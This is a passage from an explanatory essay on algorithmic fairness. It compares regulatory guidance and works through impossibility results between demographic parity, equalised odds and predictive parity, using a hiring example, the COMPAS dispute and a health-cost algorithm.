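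The requirement concerns correctness, which normally means agreement with the labels. A model that perfectly copied the firm's past decisions would be equally correct for men and women, so there would be no difference to explain. ISO/IEC partly covers this problem in its advice on data, which suggests checking the ratio of positive to negative examples within each group. That ratio is 50 to 50 for the men and 30 to 70 for the women. The specification does not require equal ratios, but the check would alert the developer to the gap.

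A fairness test is also less reliable on a small data set. The 20-point difference between the true positive rates comes from only 50 men and 30 women. Its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 30), or about 11 points, so chance could account for much of it. This sample is too small to test reliably against a tolerance of 10 points.

The ICO and AIST put more emphasis on explaining decisions than on setting limits. The ICO considers it good practice to document the chosen approach, the disadvantage it addresses and any trade-offs, and notes that this may be legally required in some contexts. AIST expects common practice to develop over time. For now, it sees a strong need for developers to be able to explain their reasoning and what they built, because laws against unfavourable treatment often do not specify what an automated system must do.

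| Guidance | Formal criteria | Who chooses | What the developer should record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's 2025 definition | None | The business judges whether bias is justified | Measures against bias, under other items of the guidelines |
| ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 | Lists several | The business | The experts ask it to specify the attributes and the criterion |
| ISO/IEC, 2021 report | Lists several | The organisation | – |
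| ISO/IEC, 2024 specification | Requires testable limits on correctness | The organisation, with stakeholders | The limits, set in advance, and the reasons for them |
| ICO | Describes two in a loan example | The organisation | The choice, the reasons and any trade-offs |
| Leslie and colleagues | Define six | The project team, within the law | Possibly reasons for differences between groups |
| AIST | Requires a definition that can become a formula | The developer, unless a law sets a target | How the developers reasoned and what they built |

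### Definitions for language models

The formulas assume that a system gives each person a favourable or unfavourable answer, and that the developer knows who belongs to which group. A credit model fits this description, but a chatbot writing a story about an engineer does not, so the developer cannot calculate a true positive rate for the story.

ISO/IEC limits its 2024 specification to classification and regression, in which a model predicts a category or a number. AIST points out that ready-made methods for correcting data assume tables with known protected attributes, so developers cannot apply them directly to large collections of text. It adds that even defining a fairness metric for language is difficult, as is assessing what generative AI produces.

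The criteria become usable again when a company gives a language model a narrower task. If the model sorts job applications into "invite" and "reject", a developer can compare the rates for men and women. This tests only that use of the model and provides little information about the training text, since the same model might sort applications evenly and still describe women and men differently in letters of recommendation.

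### Can anyone verify an open definition?

The best argument for leaving the definition open is that fairness depends on the use, so a single formula would be wrong for many systems. Giving aid to all groups at the same rate could deprive the people who need it most, and discharging hospital patients at the same rate could endanger the sicker group. AIST also observes that ideas of fairness can shift within years, and it advises developers to study current public opinion before they choose a definition.

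The objection to letting developers define fairness is that nobody can verify compliance. Two firms with identical models could both follow the guidance and reach opposite conclusions about whether the models are fair. Firms also have a commercial interest in choosing whichever criterion their models already meet. For example, a company whose model copied a prejudiced recruiter's decisions could choose predictive parity and report a perfect result.

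The argument that fairness depends on context is a good reason to let a hospital and a lender use different criteria, but it does not justify letting the lender keep its criterion vague or change it after the test. Once the lender has committed to a formula, which people to compare and a maximum difference, an outsider with the data can check whether its model passes. ISO/IEC's 2024 specification and AIST's method are both steps toward this kind of check. Japan's 2025 definition is not, although a business could use either method to make it more specific.

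Fixing the criterion in advance lets outsiders verify the result, but a developer can still choose a criterion that serves its own interests. An outsider might confirm that the true positive rates are equal and never learn that the hiring rates differ by 20 points. The developer could address this by reporting all the group rates, whichever one it considers decisive. This would take little extra work, since every percentage in the table of the model's recommendations comes from the same counts of people hired and people recommended. The developer would still have to defend its choice of criterion, but critics could see the results under the other criteria.

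## Can a system meet several fairness criteria at once?

A system usually cannot meet several fairness criteria exactly at the same time. If two groups have different base rates, a model that makes mistakes in both directions cannot satisfy demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together, whatever algorithm the developer uses. Researchers proved versions of this in 2016 and 2017, during a dispute about software that American courts use to assess defendants. A developer who accepts small differences between groups may be able to satisfy the criteria approximately, depending on the base rates and the model's accuracy.

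### The conflict in the hiring example

If the firm's records are correct, the 50 men and 30 women it hired were the suitable applicants. A model with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% for both sexes would then select 40 suitable and 10 unsuitable men (50 in total), and 24 suitable and 14 unsuitable women (38 in total).

The model satisfies equalised odds. It fails demographic parity because it selects 50% of men and 38% of women, and it fails predictive parity because 80% of the men it selects are suitable but only 63% of the women. The model is equally accurate for both sexes, correctly judging 80 of the 100 applicants in each group. But it wrongly selects a fifth of the unsuitable applicants in each group, and 70 unsuitable women applied compared with 50 unsuitable men.

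The developer could leave the men's results alone and change the women's to meet a different criterion.

| | Selected | True positive rate | False positive rate | Selections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Women, with equalised odds | 38 | 24 of 30 (80%) | 14 of 70 (20%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |
| Women, with predictive parity | 30 | 24 of 30 (80%) | 6 of 70 (9%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
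| Women, with demographic parity | 50 | 30 of 30 (100%) | 20 of 70 (29%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |

The last row is the best case for demographic parity. Even a model that finds every suitable woman must also select 20 unsuitable ones to reach 50, so only 60% of the women it selects are suitable. The developer could lower the figure for men to 60% by making the model worse for them, so that it selected 30 suitable and 20 unsuitable men. Demographic parity and predictive parity would then both hold, but the model would pass over 20 suitable men and no suitable women.

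### Why unequal base rates force a choice

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the conflict between predictive parity and equal error rates with a single equation. It uses four quantities for each group:

- p, the base rate
- TPR, the true positive rate
- FPR, the false positive rate
- PPV, the positive predictive value, which is the share of positive predictions that are right

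In a group of N people, pN have the outcome and (1 − p)N do not. The model therefore makes TPR × pN correct positive predictions and FPR × (1 − p)N false ones. PPV also determines the number of false positives for each correct one, so

[FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p] = (1 − PPV) / PPV

and, after rearranging,

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

For the men in the example, this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. For the women under equalised odds, it gives 0.43 × 0.58 × 0.8, which is also 0.2.

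Suppose FPR, PPV and TPR are the same for both sexes. Then the only term that can differ is p / (1 − p), which is 1 for men and 0.43 for women. The equation can hold for both only if both sides are zero, which means the model either never selects an unsuitable person or selects nobody. For example, with a false positive rate of 20%, the model would select 14 unsuitable women. For them to make up only 20% of the women selected, it would also have to select 56 suitable women, but only 30 suitable women applied.

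The conflict between demographic parity and equalised odds has an even shorter proof, which Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, published from the Dutch justice ministry's research centre. A group's selection rate q is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by

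q₁ − q₂ = (p₁ − p₂) × (TPR − FPR).

In the hiring example, this difference is 0.2 × 0.6, or the 12 percentage points between 50% and 38%. It disappears only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, which would make the firm's selections no better than random.

Bargh and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical bank that preselects mortgage applications. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers repay on time, compared with only 10% of the 2,000 young workers. Choosing 30% of each group at random would satisfy both criteria but would not help the bank identify who will repay. A useful model could select 30% of each group and include 70% of its reliable payers, but it would also select 10% of the experienced workers who will not repay and 26% of the young workers who will not.

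### The result for scores

Many systems give people a score, such as a 70% chance of repaying, and leave the decision to someone else. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions for such scores:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who score 0.7, 70% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
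- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome also get the same average score in both groups.

They proved that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict every outcome perfectly.

The proof needs few assumptions. Everyone belongs to one of two groups and either has the outcome or does not. The developer knows how often each combination of features leads to the outcome. Real developers have to estimate this, so they are in a worse position than the proof assumes. The features may reveal the group completely, so access to the protected attribute would not help. The result holds however the scores are produced, so it applies equally to a human recruiter.

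Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Balance makes x and y the same in both groups, so each group must satisfy (1 − p)x + py = p. In the hiring example, the equations are

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 for men, and
0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3 for women.

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions.

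Calibration is stricter than predictive parity because it also covers low scores. Suppose a model selected 80% of the suitable applicants of each sex and no unsuitable ones. It would satisfy equalised odds and predictive parity but not calibration, because 17% of the rejected men (10 of 60) would be suitable, compared with 8% of the rejected women (6 of 76).

### The COMPAS dispute

The COMPAS tool scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been labelled high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, Black people were about half as likely as white people to have been labelled low-risk.

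The vendor, Northpointe (now equivant), rejected the finding in its *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that these statistics ignored the groups' different base rates. It used predictive parity instead and found that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups.

Chouldechova checked both measures on ProPublica's data, which covered 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. COMPAS satisfied predictive parity when "high risk" meant a score above 4 or any higher cutoff, but error rates differed between the two groups across the range of cutoffs. In these records, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so the odds of reoffending, p / (1 − p), were 1.04 and 0.64. With equal positive predictive values, the ratio of the false positive rate to the true positive rate had to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

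ProPublica and Northpointe could both be correct because they had measured different things. Northpointe counted how many of the people labeled high-risk reoffended, which a judge needs to know to interpret the label. ProPublica counted how many of the people who did not reoffend had been labeled high-risk, which matters more to a defendant who will not commit another crime.

Predictive parity gives that defendant little protection. Chouldechova showed that if a high-risk label adds a fixed amount to the penalty, the average penalties for non-reoffenders in the two groups differ by that amount multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the label added 12 months and the false positive rates were 40% and 20%, non-reoffenders in the group with the higher rate would serve 2.4 months longer on average.

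### How large the conflict is in practice

The impossibility proofs concern exact equality, which few developers need. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) examines whether false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive value (PPV) can all be similar across groups. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, it reports many solutions when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differ by up to 20.

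In the hiring example, where the gap is 20 points, the original model cannot meet the tolerance. Even if the developer moved the women's rates by the full 5 points, to 85% and 15%, only 71% of the selected women would be suitable, compared with 80% of the selected men. A more accurate model could meet the tolerance by selecting 40 suitable and 6 unsuitable men, and 25 suitable and 5 unsuitable women.

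| | Men | Women | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 83% | 3 |
| False positive rate | 12% | 7% | 5 |
| Selections that are right | 87% | 83% | 4 |
| Selection rate | 46% | 30% | 16 |

Equalised odds and predictive parity now hold approximately, so improving the model can ease the conflict between them. Improving the model does not help with demographic parity, which Bell and colleagues left out of this set of criteria. The gap in selection rates has grown from 12 points to 16 because a more accurate model follows the unequal base rates more closely.

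Bell and colleagues also tested 32 combinations of a prediction task and a sensitive attribute, from five real data sets. In all but three, they could select some share of the people and meet all three criteria within the tolerance. One of the three exceptions was a German exam in Ukraine, where 27% of rural and 9% of urban students had the outcome. A task about travel times in New York had a slightly larger gap between racial groups, but all three criteria could be met when selecting 5% to 55% of the people. Its base rates ranged from 49% to 69%, so p / (1 − p) varied by a factor of only 2.4, compared with 3.9 for the exam.

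These results are encouraging, but real models would probably do worse. The researchers used recorded outcomes to select people, which shows that a suitable selection exists but not that a developer could train a model to find it. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), a position paper, nevertheless recommends keeping several inconsistent criteria and aiming for small disparities on all of them, which is reasonable where base rates are close.

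Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, calculated how close a model can come to satisfying both demographic parity and equalised odds. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR must be at least the gap in base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR. The original hiring model, with its 12-point gap in selection rates and equal error rates, is exactly at this limit. If a regulator allowed at most 5 points for each gap, TPR − FPR could not exceed (0.05 + 0.05) / 0.2, or 0.5. A model as accurate as the hiring model, where the difference is 0.6, would break the rule however the developer adjusted it.

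Matsui Smola and Smola tested the limit on income data from two sources and on COMPAS. Methods that try to strip group information from the features mostly fell well short of the limit. Setting separate, partly random thresholds for each group reached it, up to exact equalised odds. Reaching equalised odds removed the model's extra accuracy for the group whose outcomes were easier to predict, without reducing accuracy for the other group.

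The choice of criterion can also decide whether a correction looks successful. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied group-specific thresholds in eight evaluations, once for demographic parity and once for equalised odds. For one model of student performance, the method cut the equalised odds gap by 64% but the demographic parity gap by only 9%. For a health care model, it cut the equalised odds gap by 12% and the demographic parity gap by 81%. Narla ran each correction separately, so these numbers do not measure how much meeting one criterion worsens results on the other. A developer could still report whichever result looked better.

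A loan model in the same experiments shows that parity can be reached without benefiting poor borrowers. The model originally predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After the correction the rates were nearly equal, because the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, up from less than 4%. Only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. Part of the increase in predicted defaults came from a change in what the thresholds were optimised for.

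### Choosing by the cost of each error

Developers who cannot satisfy every criterion can ask which mistake does the most harm. If the worst mistake is detaining someone who would not have reoffended, they should compare false positive rates rather than the true positive rates that mattered in the hospital example. Chouldechova considers demographic parity well suited to jobs and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

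Another approach is to weight each type of error by its harm and minimise the total. Suppose missing a reoffender is r times as bad as wrongly labelling someone high risk. The high-risk label is then worthwhile when the probability of reoffending exceeds 1 / (1 + r). Chouldechova cites estimates of r from 2.6 to more than 15, which put the threshold between 28% and about 6%. With a calibrated score, the same threshold would apply to everyone, and the developer would accept any resulting differences in error rates between groups.

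This makes the trade-off explicit, but people disagree about how bad each error is, and the errors harm different people. A bad hire mostly harms the firm, while rejecting a suitable applicant mostly harms the applicant. If the firm sets r by itself, it will probably give too little weight to the applicant's loss.

### Changing the decision

The harm from unequal error rates also depends on what happens to the people a model selects. Some courts use risk scores to decide who gets support and supervision intended to prevent reoffending. A false positive then leads to unnecessary help instead of a longer sentence, and people wrongly rated as low risk have the most reason to complain. The equation still holds, but the errors may be much less serious.

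An employer could similarly use its model only to decide whom to invite to a work test. The test would add information about borderline applicants and so reduce both kinds of error. Bell and colleagues found that selecting fewer people can help too, because the highest-ranked candidates are more often suitable. But a firm that invites fewer people also turns away more people who are suitable.

Bateni, Chan and Eitel-Porter (2022), in *AI Fairness*, suggest keeping the model neutral, so that people with the same qualifications get the same score, and letting the organisation adjust for past disadvantage afterwards. Outsiders could then see how large the adjustment was. The organisation would still have to decide whether and how much to adjust, and in many jurisdictions the law forbids adjustments based on sex or race at either stage.

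Developers can also change the data. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) proposes adjusting them to match an imagined world in which the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome. If women's base rate in that world were also 50%, the original model's error rates would satisfy all three criteria. The approach requires a theory of how sex affected the outcome, and the criteria hold only for the adjusted outcomes. If the outcome is loan repayment, for example, adjusting the records does not improve anyone's ability to repay.

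Finally, an organisation can decide not to use the model. Amsterdam invested heavily in Smart Check, a tool for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, and followed emerging best practices. City officials found in a pilot that it was still not fair and effective, according to a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists three impact assessments for the tool and records it as out of use since September 2023.

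### What this means for a guideline that names no criterion

A guideline that requires "fairness" without naming a criterion cannot reasonably mean all of them, since hardly any useful model could comply when base rates differ. If meeting any one criterion is enough, a model can comply and still fail another. The firm in the hiring example could report equal error rates, and a rejected woman could point out that the model selected 50 men and 38 women. More careful testing would not settle their disagreement, because both figures are correct.

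Adding more criteria would not solve this. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if the groups' data differ at all, a model can pass any finite list of tests and still fail another. Many of those further tests would measure differences that nobody cares about, so the theorem is mainly a reason to choose criteria deliberately.

The right criterion depends on the use, so a guideline could set one for each kind of decision or have developers commit to one before testing. Either way, developers should also report the base rates. Bargh and colleagues recommend checking base rates before enforcing demographic parity, a criterion many legal and professional frameworks use. A regulator could also use the base rates to work out in advance whether its tolerances are achievable.

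Requirements to clean the training data face the same limit. Matsui Smola and Smola show that if base rates differ between groups, features that carry no information about group membership, either overall or among people with the same outcome, cannot help predict the outcome. A developer can avoid this conflict by changing the labels until the base rates match, but has a reason to do so only if they already consider the original difference unfair or mistaken.

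## Can bias in data be identified before fairness is defined?

Developers can find some faults in data, such as wrong entries, without any view about fairness. But to decide whether a difference between groups, such as the gap of 20 percentage points in the hiring table, is a bias, they have to know how it arose and decide which causes would make it unfair. The table doesn't show what caused the gap or provide a standard for judging the causes.

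*A Conceptual Model for Context Awareness in Ethical Data Management* (2025) defines the fairness of data as "lack of bias". *Bias by Design* (2025), a paper on AI in health care, compares existing definitions of bias and finds that they imply a judgment that the results are undesirable, unjust or harmful. Combining the two is circular, because a developer would have to find bias to decide whether data are fair, but would need an idea of what is unfair to identify the bias.

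### Three explanations of the hiring table

The firm hired 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. Suppose it hired only qualified people, and hired every qualified man. At least three explanations then fit the women's figures. The recruiters may have turned down qualified women. Fewer women may have been qualified, because they had less access to training. Or the firm may have lost some records, such as applications for part-time posts.

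| | Discrimination | Unequal opportunity | Missing records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who applied | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Women who were qualified | 50 | 30 | 100 |
| Women the firm hired | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Women hired, in the surviving records | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Correction | Change 20 labels to "hired" | None, or change 20 labels | Add the 100 lost records |
| Women hired, in the corrected data | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100, or 50 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

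The surviving records are identical in all three cases, but each case needs a different correction, and the wrong one makes the data worse. If the firm lost records and the developer responds by changing 20 labels, the model will learn that 20 unqualified women should have got the job.

Unequal opportunity is the hardest case because the labels are accurate. A developer who wants to predict who can do the job on the first day should keep the labels unchanged. One who wants to find people who would do well after training might change the labels of the 20 women who would have qualified if they had had the same chances as the men, but the records do not show who those women are.

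A short formula shows why the table cannot settle the matter. The hiring rate in the surviving records is

q × h × r,

where q is the share of the group that was qualified, h is the share of qualified people whom the firm hired, and r is the chance that a hired person's record survived, divided by the same chance for all applicants in the group. For women, the result is 0.3 in each case:

- discrimination: 0.5 × 0.6 × 1
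- unequal opportunity: 0.3 × 1 × 1
- missing records: 0.5 × 1 × 0.6

The developer knows the product but none of the three factors. The product could also reflect a mix of causes, as in 0.4 × 0.75 × 1, where the gap comes partly from discrimination and partly from unequal opportunity.

Adding more columns to the data would help only up to a point. Exam results could distinguish discrimination from unequal opportunity, but only if the exam measured men and women equally well, so the exam results would also have to be checked for bias. Kusner and Loftus (2020) explain in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that many different causal models, or accounts of which variables influence which, can produce the same data set. In their example, the records could look identical whether or not religion affects who gets a work visa.

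Kusner and Loftus therefore recommend experiments and expert knowledge. The firm could give its recruiters pairs of applications that differ only in whether the name is a man's or a woman's. A difference in the ratings would be good evidence of discrimination. But such experiments can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of a person are as easy to change as a name. This one would also test today's recruiters rather than those who made the old decisions.

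Researchers can also disagree about what a data set shows even when they are asking the same question. *Policy advice and best practices on bias and fairness in AI* (Alvarez, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 29 teams used the same data to study the link between football players' skin colour and red cards. The teams chose different methods and got widely varying results.

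### Two assumptions about what data reflect

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) gave the best-known account of this problem in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. They separate the qualities a decision should depend on (the construct space) from the recorded data (the observed space) and the decisions (the decision space). For example, an employer who cares about applicants' knowledge of the job might have data only on their years of experience, and a university that cares about perseverance might have only applicants' answers to a questionnaire.

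Friedler and colleagues define fairness as a version of individual fairness, in which people with similar qualities should get similar decisions. Nobody can observe these qualities directly, so the developer has to assume something about how the data relate to them. Their paper describes two such assumptions.

| | "What you see is what you get" | "We're all equal" |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Differences between people in the data closely match differences in the qualities | Groups have nearly the same distribution of the qualities, whatever the data show |
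| Meaning of the 20-point gap | Men and women in this set of applicants differed in ability | Something distorted the records |
| Suitable correction | Reduce random errors and treat similar records alike | Change the data or the decisions until the groups' results are similar |
| Correction to avoid | Equalising the groups' rates | Treating similar records alike and leaving the gap in place |

The four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb for employment, relies on the assumption of equality. A group's hiring rate is suspect if it is less than 80% of another group's. In the hiring table, the women's rate is 60% of the men's, so the gap is suspect under the rule, whatever caused it.

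Friedler and colleagues prove that each kind of correction achieves its aim if its assumption holds, and they argue that no method works under both assumptions. The truth may lie between the two assumptions. Suppose 50 men and 40 women were qualified, and the recruiters hired only 30 of those women. A developer who trusts the data will repeat the ten wrongful rejections, while one who assumes equality will raise the women's figure to 50 and count ten unqualified women as qualified.

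"We're all equal" can also express a policy that any difference in ability between groups should not count against people, because it comes from circumstances outside their control, such as the quality of the local school. Friedler and colleagues treat both versions as one assumption because the mathematics is the same.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, object that this merges two moral questions. They distinguish innate potential from the abilities people have developed. They call inequalities that turn equal potential into unequal ability "life's bias", and distortion between ability and the data "measurement bias". In the hiring example, unequal access to training is life's bias. Recruiters who underrate qualified women introduce measurement bias, if the label "hired" is supposed to measure ability.

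Hertweck and colleagues conclude that the justice of a group difference does not settle which fairness criterion to use. They give two counterexamples to the rule that demographic parity should be required when, and only when, the difference comes from injustice or faulty measurement. Surgery is a simple case where the rule looks doubtful. If unjust schooling kept some people from becoming surgeons, they have a claim to training, but a hospital should not let them operate without it. A developer may therefore know why a gap exists, agree that the cause was unjust, and still have to decide whether this particular system should correct it.

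Poe and El Mestari (2023) argue in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* that bias ordinarily means deviation from a true value in machine learning, but fairness researchers use the word for differences in results between groups, so a true value can count as biased. In their view, this moves from what is to what ought to be without an argument. They say that removing real differences makes the data "reflect a false world".

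The criticism that the double meaning conceals a moral judgment is right, and it is strongest when the labels are accurate, as with unequal opportunity. It is weaker in the case of discrimination. The true hiring rate for women was 30%, but a developer who wants to predict ability needs the share who were qualified, which would be 50%. Both figures are facts, and choosing between them requires deciding what the model is for.

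### Metrics that preserve inequality and metrics that change it

A developer can make one of these assumptions without noticing when choosing a fairness metric. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell offer a simple test for this in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*. A metric is "bias preserving" if a classifier that reproduces every label in the data would always satisfy it, and "bias transforming" otherwise.

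In the hiring example, a model that copies every one of the firm's decisions satisfies equalised odds, as shown earlier, but not demographic parity. Equalised odds is therefore bias preserving and demographic parity is bias transforming. Wachter and colleagues applied this test to 20 metrics from a 2018 review and found that 13 were bias preserving. A model that copies every decision satisfies all 13 at once, which does not contradict the impossibility theorems because they do not apply when prediction is perfect.

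Wachter and colleagues also explain that some metrics require equal rates only among people who share a characteristic, such as salary, and so treat that characteristic as a legitimate reason for a difference. Equalised odds does this with the label itself. A developer who applies it to the hiring records therefore accepts the recruiters' decisions as a legitimate reason to favour men.

Wachter and colleagues list individual fairness as bias transforming, which does not quite match the classification by Friedler and colleagues, who associate it with trust in the data. A model that perfectly copies prejudiced decisions treats equally able men and women differently, so it fails individual fairness if similarity is measured by ability. But if the developer takes the measure of similarity from the records, the prejudice can return with it. The name of a criterion therefore does not always show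 which assumption a developer has made.

Wachter and colleagues recommend bias transforming metrics for decisions about people, arguing that EU law aims to reduce existing inequality as well as to prevent new discrimination. If a company uses a bias preserving metric in an area where unjustified inequality is already established, it may give claimants initial evidence of discrimination and so have to justify itself in court.

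Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that bias transforming metrics can also do harm. A lender that enforces equal approval rates may lend to people who cannot repay because past discrimination has kept their pay low. Some of them could go bankrupt, which would worsen the inequality. Wachter and colleagues also state that their argument assumes at least some existing inequality is wrong, and that a reader who denies this can reject the argument.

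### The health algorithm that predicted costs

The earlier example of a label that measures the wrong thing, medical costs used to predict who needs care, comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), a study of a real commercial algorithm. The researchers had access to the algorithm's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later outcomes, which is rare for outsiders.

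American health systems used the algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex health needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered about 200 million people a year. The algorithm used insurance claims from one year to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next, and it did not use race as an input.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The researchers compared the scores with the patients' costs in the following year and with their health, measured by the number of active chronic conditions and test results such as blood pressure and blood sugar.

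Among patients with the same score, at the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the last patients on each side were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used data on illnesses that would not be available to any model in advance, so this increase measures the size of the problem rather than the improvement a better model would achieve.

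The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. The gap in health arose because Black patients had costs $1,801 lower per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but the researchers suggest that poverty, lack of transport, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes may have reduced the care that Black patients received.

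Different criteria therefore give opposite verdicts on the same scores.

| Comparison | Result | Who appears to be at a disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Share selected automatically | Black patients were 12% of the sample and 18% of those selected | White patients |
| Later costs at the same score | Roughly equal | Neither group |
| Illness at the same score, 97th percentile | Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions | Black patients |

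Enforcing demographic parity here would have taken places away from Black patients, who were sicker. The researchers could call the result biased against Black patients because the programme's stated purpose was to help people with complex health needs. They accept that the manufacturer reasonably chose to predict costs, since the programme was also meant to save money. If saving money had been its only purpose, the same figures would have been much weaker evidence of a fault.

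The researchers next trained three models in the same way, each with a different label, and tested them on patients not in the training data. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Black patients in the group | The group's share of all costs | The group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
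| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones, so whether it was more accurate depended on what the hospital wanted to predict.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with one that combined costs and health, keeping the same inputs and training process, the excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

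Doctors' judgment had made much less difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random among those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

This is strong evidence that developers can find and reduce a serious bias in labels. But the researchers could check the first measure against a second one, health, while the hiring table has no such measure of ability. The health measure was also imperfect, because people who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed illnesses. If this was more common among Black patients, the real gap was even larger.

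### Faults that developers can find first

Developers find and correct many faults in data without settling these questions. They can notice that a group is missing, that an entry is wrong, that similar cases have different labels, or that a model makes more mistakes about one group than others. If this is what guidelines mean by bias, a developer hardly needs a theory of fairness to start work.

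Wrong entries support this objection best. If a record gives an applicant's age as 190, or lists a longtime employee as rejected, the developer can check the original documents. People who disagree about whether the hiring gap is unfair can still agree on this correction. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly notes that developers can often deal with errors in data collection by cleaning the data or improving the method, whereas accurate records from an industry that systematically promoted men may require politically difficult remedies.

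A missing group is also fairly easy to find, but the developer must first choose which groups to look for and which population to compare the data with. A developer is unlikely to check whether left-handed applicants are missing unless handedness might matter. The choice of population matters too, because a data set that matches the applicants may still under-represent women compared with the labour force.

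Perfect representation would not guarantee fair treatment either. *Defining bias in AI-systems* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer who uses a survey of every child in the world to design the best single curriculum. No group is missing from the data, yet the curriculum serves some children badly because it ignores their individual needs. The paper concludes that the problem is unfairness rather than bias.

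Inconsistent labels are a useful warning. If a firm hired only one of two applicants with the same qualifications, there may be an error or a relevant fact that nobody recorded. However, as with individual fairness, the developer has to decide which facts make two applicants alike. Poe and El Mestari argue that consistency is empty without such a standard.

Comparing accuracy between groups also depends on the labels. The health algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so comparing its accuracy would have missed the main problem. The comparison works better when people agree on the right answer, such as when a later biopsy confirms whether a scan showed a tumour.

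The grades that English school-leavers received in 2020 show what such checks can achieve and what their limits are. The pandemic made exams impossible, so the regulator used an algorithm that based marks partly on each school's past results. According to Wachter and colleagues, strong students at weak schools got lower marks than they deserved. After a public outcry, the authorities raised marks to match teachers' predictions. People could recognise this fault without a full theory of fairness, because most agree that a student's grade should reflect that student's work. The correction did not address the unequal schooling behind the past results, and people agree much less about whether grades should address it.

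The objection therefore holds where people already share a standard, such as an original document, a known population or a later test result. The faults that such a standard reveals may not be the most harmful ones. Ceccon and colleagues found that biased labels did more damage than missing examples, and they propose a "data bias profile" that measures under-representation, label bias and proxies together. In their experiments they knew which labels were wrong because they had changed them, whereas a developer with real hiring records has no unaltered copy for comparison.

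Better statistics can reduce the remaining need for judgment. Ferrara (2026) warns in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that ordinary measures of disparity cannot separate unjustified bias from differences that relevant features explain. These measures also become unreliable for small groups. Dividing the 200 hiring records by two sexes, five age bands and six ethnic groups would produce 60 groups of about three people each.

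Ferrara proposes a test for systems that rank people, such as job applicants. The test removes what the relevant features explain from both the ranking and the protected attribute, then checks whether the two are still related. Someone must still decide which features are relevant. In the earlier example with sales and accounts, counting the department as relevant makes the gap disappear, even if recruiters steered women towards accounts.

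## What happens when developers remove or rebalance data about people?

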